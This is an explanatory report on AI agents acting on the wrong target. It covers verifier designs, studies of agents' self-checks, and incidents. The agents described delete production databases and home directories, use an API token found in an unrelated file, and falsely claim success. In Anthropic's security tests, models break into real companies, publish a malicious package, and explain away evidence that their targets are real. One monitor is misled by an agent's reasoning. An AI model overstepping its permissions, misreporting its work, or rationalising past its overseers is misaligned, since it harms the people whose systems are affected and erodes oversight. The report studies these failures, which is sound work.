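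Suppose signs like these appear in half of the wrong-target cases, the agent always acts on them, and the false-alarm rate is again 2%. Of the 1,000 tasks, 25 with wrong targets and 931 with right ones pass, so the chance of a wrong target after a pass is about 2.6%. That is lower than the chance after a second resolution with a repeat rate of 90%, so a close look at the same object can be more useful than a second search that nearly always returns the first answer.

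To detect the wrong object, the agent needs an expectation that comes from somewhere other than that object. Counting 1.4 million rows doesn't help if the agent has no idea how many there should be. The expected property also has to differ between the likely candidates. Table names and columns won't distinguish staging from production, but row counts often will, unless someone recently copied production into staging.

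An agent can also learn less about an object after a destructive action than before it. Before running `DROP TABLE orders_test`, the agent could have checked the table's row count and latest date, but afterwards it can confirm only that the table is missing.

An agent may also fail to recognise evidence it has already received. *RUIBench* (2026) tested this with coding agents that operated robots. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. In a later analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge saw only the final images that the agent had already received. It identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a new context, so the model could often recognise failures it had missed while working on the task. The failures were not specifically wrong-target errors, but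 they suggest that an agent may overlook many of the signs that the 2.6% estimate assumes it will act on.

### A verifier that takes its target from the call

Developers often add a postcondition check to an agent's tools, which tests for something that should be true once an action has worked, such as "the invoice has a status of RECORDED". These checks are good at catching commands that did not have the effect the tool reported. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested them on tasks where a tool could report success without having made the change, or report failure or uncertainty when the requested state already held. Across 144 matched pairs of runs, the checks reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). The reduction was 0.48 for a DeepSeek model, 0.35 for a Qwen model and zero for a GPT model.

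Whether a postcondition check can catch a wrong target depends on where it gets the identifier it looks up. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) state the conditions for their verifier in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They designed it for a different problem, in which a tool may carry out an action but time out before it replies. An agent that simply retries then sends a second welcome message or records an invoice twice. After an unclear reply, their wrapper, a layer of software around each tool, checks whether the action has already taken effect and retries only if it hasn't.

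For invoices, the verifier returns true if all three of these hold, where `call` stands for the agent's tool call:

- the row exists
- `row.invoice_id = call.invoice_id`
- `row.amount = call.amount`

The verifier takes its target from the action it is testing. Suppose a user asks an agent to record 900 dollars on invoice 1024, and the agent records it on invoice 1042 instead. The verifier looks for a row with invoice number 1042 and an amount of 900, finds it, and returns true without ever using the number 1024.

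The condition for the other task, activating a customer, tests the customer's status and activation date. It doesn't specify which customer, so the software that runs the check has to get the customer's identity from another source. If it uses the tool call or the record that the call created, the result is the same as for invoices.

What the wrapper does with a call to the wrong invoice depends on the tool's reply:

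| Tool's reply | State of invoice 1042 | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Changed | Returns success without running the verifier |
| Unclear | Changed | Runs the verifier, gets "true" and returns success |
| Unclear | Not changed | Runs the verifier, gets "false" and sends the same call again |

In the last row, the timeout had left invoice 1042 unchanged, but the retry may now change it. The wrapper makes actions more reliable whether or not they target the right object.

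The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise and ignore a repeated request. The wrapper computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the call and the approximate time. A call with the wrong invoice number still gets a valid key. If the agent later corrects the number to 1024, the new call gets a different key and goes through, but the entry on invoice 1042 remains.

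Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The simulator injected timeouts, delays before a change became visible, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. On the customer task at the highest fault level, the wrapper raised the success rate from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20%. On the invoice task at that level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20%, while the success rate was already 96% without the wrapper.

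The comparison somewhat favors the wrapper, because the baseline's prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking. The reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of task and fault level. A separate test on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. The success rate was about 58% for the baseline, 80% for an agent that checked but never retried, and 72% for one that did both. None of the injected faults sent an action to the wrong record, so the experiment provides no evidence about wrong targets.

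A small change would let the invoice verifier catch some of these errors. It could compare the row with the invoice number in the user's request instead of the one in the call, and it would then find nothing recorded on invoice 1024. This works if the user gave a number. If the user asked for "Acme's March invoice", the system has to work out a second time which invoice that is, and the check will miss the error whenever the second attempt repeats the first mistake.

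*Verify by Doing* (2026) includes a written criterion that starts from the request. Its evaluator compares the requested operation and subject with the delivered result, and counts an operation that succeeded on the wrong subject as a failure. To apply the criterion, the evaluator still has to identify the right subject.

### How often agents' own checks pass incorrect work

Luo and colleagues provide the most direct figures here on how reliable a pass from an agent's own check is. They ran ten agents three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Three language models read the recordings and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, along with the result of its first round of checks. The researchers then replayed each run up to that point in a fresh environment and scored the solution with the benchmark's official tests.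 They obtained valid scores for 2,498 of the 2,549 runs they replayed.

On average, 31.93% of the first complete solutions were correct. The agents' checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the incorrect solutions and passed 90.25% of the correct ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was incorrect 92.65% of the time, but agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors their checks exposed. The table shows the percentages for four of the agents and the average for all ten.

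| Agent's model | Correct at first | Incorrect solutions that checks exposed | Correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| Average of ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 51.5 |

These checks did provide information, since a pass raised the chance that a solution was correct from 32% to about 52%. The chance after a pass also depends on how often the model's solutions are correct before checking. Qwen3.5-9B's checks caught a larger share of errors than GPT-5.5's, but the solutions it passed were much less likely to be correct because so few of its solutions were correct overall.

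None of these figures separates wrong-target errors from other false passes. Under the instructions given to the three annotating models, a successful existence check counts as a pass, and an error counts as exposed when the output visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent doesn't notice at first. The 61.43% therefore measures how often evidence of an error appeared, and agents may have recognised it less often.

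The recordings contain the agents' commands, so a researcher could count how many of the missed errors involved the wrong file, folder or service. The share might be small on this benchmark. Each task ran in its own environment, where an agent probably has fewer chances to confuse two similar systems than it would at a company with separate staging and production databases.

Luo and colleagues also tried to teach better checking. They had a smaller model produce a complete solution and GLM-5.2 check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. They told GLM-5.2 not to derive the expected result of a check from the implementation being checked. An agent could obey that rule and still compare a correct expected answer with a file in the wrong folder. Other instructions are more relevant to wrong targets because they require evidence from the actual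 final files or environment, with the working directory visible. Training raised the success rates of three Qwen models on TerminalBench2.1 by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. The researchers did not test the instructions separately, so the results do not show how much any one of them contributed. The results also do not show whether the trained models became better at noticing a wrong target.

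## Recorded cases of the wrong environment, host or folder

Outside experiments, wrong-target errors mostly become public when an agent has destroyed someone's data. The owner usually knows what the agent destroyed but seldom publishes the agent's earlier commands or any later check. It is therefore easier to tell that an agent acted on the wrong object than to tell why it did so or whether a check then passed.

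### PocketOS: a staging task that ended in production

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send this instruction:

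`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

The volume held production data, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation.

The intended object is less clear here than in the `orders_test` example, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane wanted a task done in staging, so a production volume was the wrong target for any operation. The agent also chose the wrong operation, since deleting even a staging volume would have gone beyond its task.

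Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the volume's identifier. The deletion command includes it, so no default setting supplied the target at that point, but an identifier like `3d2c42fb` doesn't show which environment a volume belongs to. The agent may have copied it from a settings file or picked the wrong entry from a list. Staging and production may also have shared one volume. Environment names next to the identifiers would help an agent choosing from a list, but they might not help if the volume was shared. The agent's earlier commands could show where the identifier came from, but Crane published only the deletion.

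Neither account mentions a check after the deletion. If the agent had looked up volume `3d2c42fb` on Railway, it would presumably have found that the volume no longer existed, which is also what it would expect after deleting a staging volume. Crane doesn't explain how he discovered the loss. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and asked the agent for an explanation. The case therefore shows an action on the wrong target, but not a false confirmation.

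Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the command and about the agent finding the token on the user's machine. The two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane writes that Railway tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists restrict where a program can act, so none of them could have been limited to managing domains, as Crane thought his was. A token limited to staging should still have blocked the deletion.

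Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and he was left with a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway also keeps separate copies offsite. Crane wrote his account before the data was recovered, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. Crane and Railway both confirmed the restoration, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

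Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, and the company later extended this to deletions by programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but an agent or a person can still pick the wrong volume. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer found two volumes attached to the same database at the same path, which stopped the database from starting. The customer deleted one with the `volumeDelete` command, then asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) because the deleted volume held the production data. Checking that only one volume remained would not have revealed the mistake, because one would remain whichever volume the customer deleted.

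### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It also said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent's account of what went wrong.

When the agent wrote this explanation, the conversation already contained the command, news of the damage and a demand for an explanation. A language model can write a plausible account from that material whether or not it describes what led to the command. The same words could come from an agent that had mistaken the volume for a staging volume or from one that had never considered the environment.

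Parts of the agent's confession can be checked against other evidence. A log of its commands would show whether it opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. Crane confirms that the rules it quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. But neither the log nor the rules can confirm that the agent believed the deletion would stay within staging, which is the part that would explain its choice of target.

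Agents can also be wrong about the damage they have done. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to "panicking" and destroying months of work. According to Vanlightly, it also told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would be impossible. Lemkin tried one and recovered his data.

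A model can also build a false account from whatever is in its conversation. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant whose chat history contained an automated system alert. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model falsely claimed that it had been given a follow-up task about the alert and told the user to change the computer's disk permissions.

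A better way to investigate the PocketOS deletion would be to find the command that first returned the volume's identifier. Investigators could also restore a copy of the system to its state just before the deletion and run the agent many times, with and without an environment label on each volume. If the deletion were much rarer with the labels, that would be evidence that the agent had been confused about the environment.

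### Claude Opus 5 and the disposable database

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the opening of a Reddit post in which the developer complains that the agent erased everything within ten minutes. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller reconstruction in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database at Supabase, a hosting service, and let it run commands and repair problems with the database's structure and content.

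The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure by running files of commands, called migrations, in order. To work out what structure the migrations produce, Prisma empties a disposable second database, called a shadow database, and replays them there. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address in the `--shadow-database-url` option. Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

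The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Madden (2026) explains why there was no warning in a post on Prisma's blog, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address. Prisma then wipes whatever database it finds there without asking for confirmation. According to Prisma's documentation, another command, `migrate dev`, also resets manually configured shadow databases when it starts. Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tools more than of the agents, and he is promoting a new version of Prisma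 that has no shadow database.

Prisma emptied the production database when it should have emptied a disposable one. Antipov's headline attributes the loss to the agent confusing production with a test environment. The command is consistent with that, but the agent may instead have known that the address led to production and not known that Prisma would empty it, since a command that compares two structures sounds harmless. A clear "production" label on the address could have prevented the mistake if the agent had confused the environments, but might have made no difference if it had misunderstood the option.

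A person can make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the Railway user azarapersi describes running `prisma migrate diff` with a production address in the same option. The database was healthy and had 66 migrations applied before the command, and it had no tables afterwards.

The command's output would not normally reveal the error. It shows the difference between the structure in the migrations and the structure it is compared with, which should be the same whichever database Prisma emptied to calculate it. An agent that read only the output could reasonably conclude that the comparison had worked.

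In the Opus 5 case, the agent found the damage itself. Antipov reports that after several minutes of routine updates, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), an article by the security company Secure.com, gives the same sequence. Neither account explains why the agent checked or exactly what it examined.

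If the agent queried the production database, it was checking the same wrong object it had acted on, but this check could reveal the mistake because it looked for data that should still have been there. An agent that has just dropped `orders_test` and checks only that the table is gone would find what it expected, even in the wrong database. Checking what an action should have left alone can therefore expose some wrong-target errors, even over the same connection. It works best when the damage is widespread. If the agent dropped only `orders_test` from production, every other table would be intact, and checking those tables would reveal nothing wrong.

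### Files and folders that misdirect an agent

Madden describes a real case similar to the `orders_test` example. An agent asked to change one field in a database's structure dropped 87 tables in production, because the project's settings file, `.env`, contained the production address and the tool did not check which environment that was.

Infrastructure tools can also take a whole list of targets from a file. Terraform, a program for creating and removing cloud resources, tracks the resources it manages in a state file. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Alexey Grigorev wanted to move one website onto the same cloud infrastructure as another. A cleanup of duplicate resources then destroyed the production setup recorded in the state file, including two and a half years of data. If an agent checks such a cleanup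 by using Terraform to list what remains in the same state file, an empty list looks like success even if the file described the wrong resources.

Agents have also deleted the wrong folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier error. The agent blamed a typo, but this is again its own explanation after the fact. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the cause was a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same variable name for different things. Suppose one part of a script stores the path of a temporary folder in `DIR`, and another part replaces it with the path of the home folder. `rm -rf "$DIR"` then deletes the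 home folder, and `ls "$DIR"` afterwards shows only that the folder in `DIR` is gone.

An agent can also choose a file name without knowing that it has a special meaning. The assistant that Wu studied wrote "task complete" notes in `HEARTBEAT.md` after finishing a task, apparently treating it as a scratch file. The surrounding software reserved that name for a control file. Any text in the file triggered a routine that told the model to reply with a short code when nothing needed attention. The software removed that code from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours the user got an empty reply to every message. If the agent had read the file back, it would have found its notes exactly as it had written them.

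### GitLab, 2017: a person on the wrong host

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair the link between two database servers. The secondary server was supposed to keep a copy of the primary but had fallen behind. The engineer needed to empty the data folder on the secondary to start a fresh copy, but emptied the one on the primary instead.

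According to GitLab's postmortem, the engineer noticed the mistake after a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already removed around 300 GB of data. GitLab restored the database from a snapshot about six hours old and lost the changes made after it was taken.

GitLab clearly meant to empty the data folder on the secondary, and the operation was right for that server. The engineer noticed the mistake too quickly for any check to have played a part. Listing the data folder in the same terminal would have shown it empty, as expected. The next step of the repair would probably have exposed the mistake, because the secondary needed to copy its data from the primary.

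One of GitLab's planned changes was to make each server's command prompt show more clearly which host and environment it belonged to. A person sees the prompt while typing, but an agent sees it only if its harness passes it to the model, and the agent still has to notice that it is on the wrong host.

### Fixes tested in development and broken in production

An agent or developer can also change the right system and check the wrong one. Wu's assistant ran in production on a Mac, but its development environment was a Linux container, an isolated system with newer versions of several basic tools. Wu reports that a fix tested only in the container shipped broken twice in one day. A new rule then required fixes to the shared framework to pass a test on the production system.

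In another of the failures, a safety wrapper relied on `timeout`, a command that limits how long a program can run. Most Linux systems include it but a standard Mac does not, so in production the wrapper reported every tool as unavailable. A test in the Linux container would have passed because `timeout` was available there.

The fix reached its intended object (*a* = *o*), but the check reached a different one (*c* ≠ *a*). The check still passed because the fix worked in development. Telling an agent to check the system it just changed would prevent this error, but would not help an agent that changed production when the user meant staging. Both agents need to check the system the user meant.

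Another of Wu's incidents comes closer to a same-target check. A function looked for a registry file in three places, but the file was somewhere else in production, so the function ran in a fallback mode for five days. Its tests passed throughout because their files were arranged according to the same wrong assumption about where the registry file would be. This is not a wrong-referent error, because the function never reached a wrong file.

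Wu examined 22 incidents between April and June 2026, each of which went unnoticed for a time while automated checks reported no problem. A person found about 70% of them by looking at the assistant's output. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so this figure doesn't show that such checks are useless. All the incidents come from one system, and its human operator and a Claude model classified them without independent reviewers. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. The full reports are public, so other researchers can check the classifications.

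### The cases against the three conditions

None of the cases in the table meets all three conditions on the published evidence. This is only weak evidence that the full error is rare, because obvious losses are more likely to become public. Customers notice when a booking system has lost its data, for example. But if an agent changes a harmless setting on the wrong server, reads it back and reports success, the developer may discover days later that the intended server never changed and conclude that the agent did nothing, which few people would write about publicly.

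| Case | Action reached a wrong object | Check reached the same object | Check passed | What revealed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, and nobody had requested a deletion | No check reported | – | Not reported |
| Opus 5 and Supabase | Yes | Probably, when the agent looked for damage | No | The agent's check for damage |
| azarapersi's database | Yes, by a person | Yes, in the database's state after the command | No | The missing tables |
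| The 87 dropped tables | Yes | No check reported | – | Not reported |
| GitLab | Yes, by a person | No check reported | – | The engineer noticed within seconds |
| Wu's control file | Yes | No check reported | – | Probably the empty replies |
| Wu's fix tested in development | No | No, the check ran in development | Yes | Failure in production |

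## When signs of the wrong target appear and the agent goes on

Anthropic has detailed recordings of several incidents in which its models acted on the wrong systems, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. The models repeatedly received evidence that they had the wrong target, but they usually carried on.

An agent interprets new observations based on what it already believes. Suppose an agent is connected to production but believes it is staging. It sees an order that arrived two minutes ago and concludes that a colleague is running a load test. It then finds 1.4 million rows and concludes that someone copied the production data into staging. Both explanations are possible, and both let the agent keep its mistaken belief.

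By Bayes' rule, an agent should multiply its odds of being on production by *L* after each observation, where *L* is the chance of seeing that observation on production divided by the chance of seeing it on staging. Suppose the agent starts at 99 to 1 in favour of staging and makes four independent observations, each with an *L* of 4. The odds should now be 256 to 99 in favour of production, a probability of about 72%. If the agent instead explains each observation away, it is in effect using an *L* of 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 for staging. If it treats each one as a sign of a realistic staging copy and uses an *L* of ½, the odds for staging rise to 1,584 to 1.

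The starting odds may be reasonable, for example because the user told the agent that it was on staging. So an agent can go wrong because someone misinformed it, because it misreads the evidence, or both. Anthropic shifted between these explanations for its own incidents.

### Three incidents in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a simulated machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits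 on where they could search. The models were meant to target a machine inside the exercise, so these were wrong-referent errors.

Claude Opus 4.7 was tasked with attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it made no progress against the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into that instead. In all four, it came to recognise that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

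A later, more detailed analysis by Anthropic, published on 9 September, follows one of these runs. The model counted 433 "real app users" and then considered which of their names was the flag. The site also contained accounts with names like `ctf@example.com` (CTF is short for "capture the flag"), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Such accounts would look like confirmation to an agent that already believed the site was part of the exercise. Near the end of the run, the model considered whether the organisers had added one of the users.

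Both companies had the same name, so the name could not settle which one was the target. Evidence that the website was real could not settle it either, because the model had decided that a real company could take part in the exercise. The model needed evidence of permission, such as a list of the systems in the exercise. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the model was authorised to access the site, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. In replays of key moments, the model raised the question of permission in its own reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

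Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a software package with hidden malicious code on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that publishing it on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack. It later dismissed this concern, taking the 2026 system date and certificate authorities it didn't recognise (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity) as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

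Neither observation was good evidence of a simulation. A model's training data ends at some date, so later dates and some unfamiliar certificates would appear on the real internet too. Checking a certificate against a published fingerprint would have been a better test, though a determined agent can dismiss even a match by assuming the simulation is a perfect replica. It would have been more useful to ask whether this registry belonged to the exercise. The agent couldn't tell from the prompt, and the people who ran the test were not in the conversation, so the safe course was to stop.

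In the remaining incident, an internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and reached the internet. It used roughly 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, reasoning about whether this internet was real. It checked a certificate's fingerprint and found an exact match, but still concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. About 450 actions later, it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that it belonged to a real company, and stopped.

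The owner of the cloud account was a good clue because it differed between the exercise's machines and everyone else's. But noticing it did not reliably make the model stop. When Anthropic replayed the run from this point, the model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. The rate fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one.

### Misinformed or biased?

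In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The prompt and the setup had led the models to take real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably". The company thought a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The 5.5% figure suggests that this caution was justified.

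In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the misconfiguration. In terms of the odds above, Anthropic had blamed only the starting odds in July and now also blamed the values of *L*.

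To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet, attributed 72% to the simulation and not addressed the question for the other 27%. For the research model, the shares identified as real were 66% when the outputs were shown on their own and 31% in its reasoning during the incident.

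The gap for Mythos 5 probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. They were also answering a direct question. In that second respect, the comparison for the research model is fairer, because it covers a period when the model was itself trying to find out whether the internet was real.

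In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. This is harder to explain as an honest mistake. If the model had acted only because it believed the internet was simulated, it should have gone ahead less often.

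The model's answers also changed as it became more committed to its plan. Anthropic paused the recording at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model chose its plan, and had fallen to almost zero by the time it published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

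The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied simulated versions of that test for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

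Biased reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic gave the recordings to a monitor, a Claude model that reads an agent's work afterwards and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer may therefore be more likely to spot a wrong target without the agent's explanation.

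Most of these experiments come from Anthropic, the company that trained the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

Anthropic has since disclosed milder incidents. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that a 9 October disclosure covered four types of unintended action, which Anthropic says had "minimal real-world impact". In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. A model might do this if it mistook the tip form for a mock-up, but Ghaffary doesn't say why this one did, so the case can't be counted as a wrong-referent error.

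### Contrary evidence in ordinary failures

Agents also overlook contrary evidence in more ordinary work. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, mostly on research questions, from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. In 68 runs (72%), something in the recording contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 32 of these it was already there when the agents made the mistake. In 41 of the 68, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on (together 88%). In one of those 19, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

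In 34 runs, the agents noticed a problem and responded to it, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. In the staging example, the equivalent would be rewriting the deletion command and sending it over the same connection.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, which leaves out every run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and recovered. The 88% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents ignore such evidence. A Claude model annotated the runs, and the researchers did not check how far human annotators would agree with it. The runs were also identified to the model as failures, which makes contradictions easier to spot than they are in the middle of a task. The study covers errors of all kinds and does not count wrong targets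 separately.

Its clearest example of a wrong target comes from a different benchmark and is not one of the 95 runs. In that example, the agent waited 81 turns for a reply from Alex Turner after sending its question to somebody else. Before sending the message, the agent had opened the chat system's user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. Two later observations showed evidence of the mistake, but the agent did not act on them and never restored the account's name.

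After the renaming, "Alex Turner" was no longer a reliable identifier. If the agent had checked whether the system had a user called Alex Turner, it would have found its own account. It would have discovered the error by comparing the permanent user number of the account it had messaged with Alex's number in the company's records, because renaming an account does not normally change its number.

### What makes an agent stop or reconsider

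Anthropic also tested what would have stopped Opus 4.7 by editing the recording at the point where the model had found the real company's website, then letting the model continue. The table shows how often the model then acted on the site, and how often it did more than read pages or data, for example by trying to get around a login.

| Added to the recording | Acted on the site | Did more than read |
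|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the site that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference because it only showed that the company was real, which the model was already treating as true. The notice worked much better because it contradicted the model's assumption that the company had agreed to take part.

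For Mythos 5, which claimed that the internet was simulated, the most effective addition was a line in a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, the model never went ahead with its original method of publishing the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

AISI's results are less encouraging. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited a summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model still attacked as often as before. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one possible reason for the different results is where the warning appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while AISI put its correction in the summary.

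In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55% of the time with one step in between, and 40% with three. If the effect of a reminder fades this way in other agents, a warning about production at the top of a long conversation may do little by the time the agent runs `DROP TABLE`.

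An agent may also settle for a substitute because it has no way to report that the intended object is gone. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it eventually broke into a stranger's machine. The research model had also lost its target. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

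These interventions came before a harmful action. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested what helps after an agent has finished and reported success. They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each of which built on the code from the previous ones. Hidden tests checked every submission, but the agents did not see the results. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests but only 51% of whole chains on average, because later requests built on mistakes that nobody had pointed out. Reviewing the code would not have helped much, because models were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct.

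Agents fixed more newly failing tests when they received a message saying only that verification had failed. Without the message, they fixed between 8% and 30% of these tests during the next request, depending on the model. With the message and one chance to repair the work, they fixed between 28% and 60%. Restarting the agent without the message did not help.

Repeating the message had diminishing returns. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of faulty submissions repaired rose from about 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of bare rejection. Cuadron and Gupta's explanation is that the name of a failing test gives the agent a fact to replace its belief about what it built, whereas a bare rejection leaves that belief unchanged.

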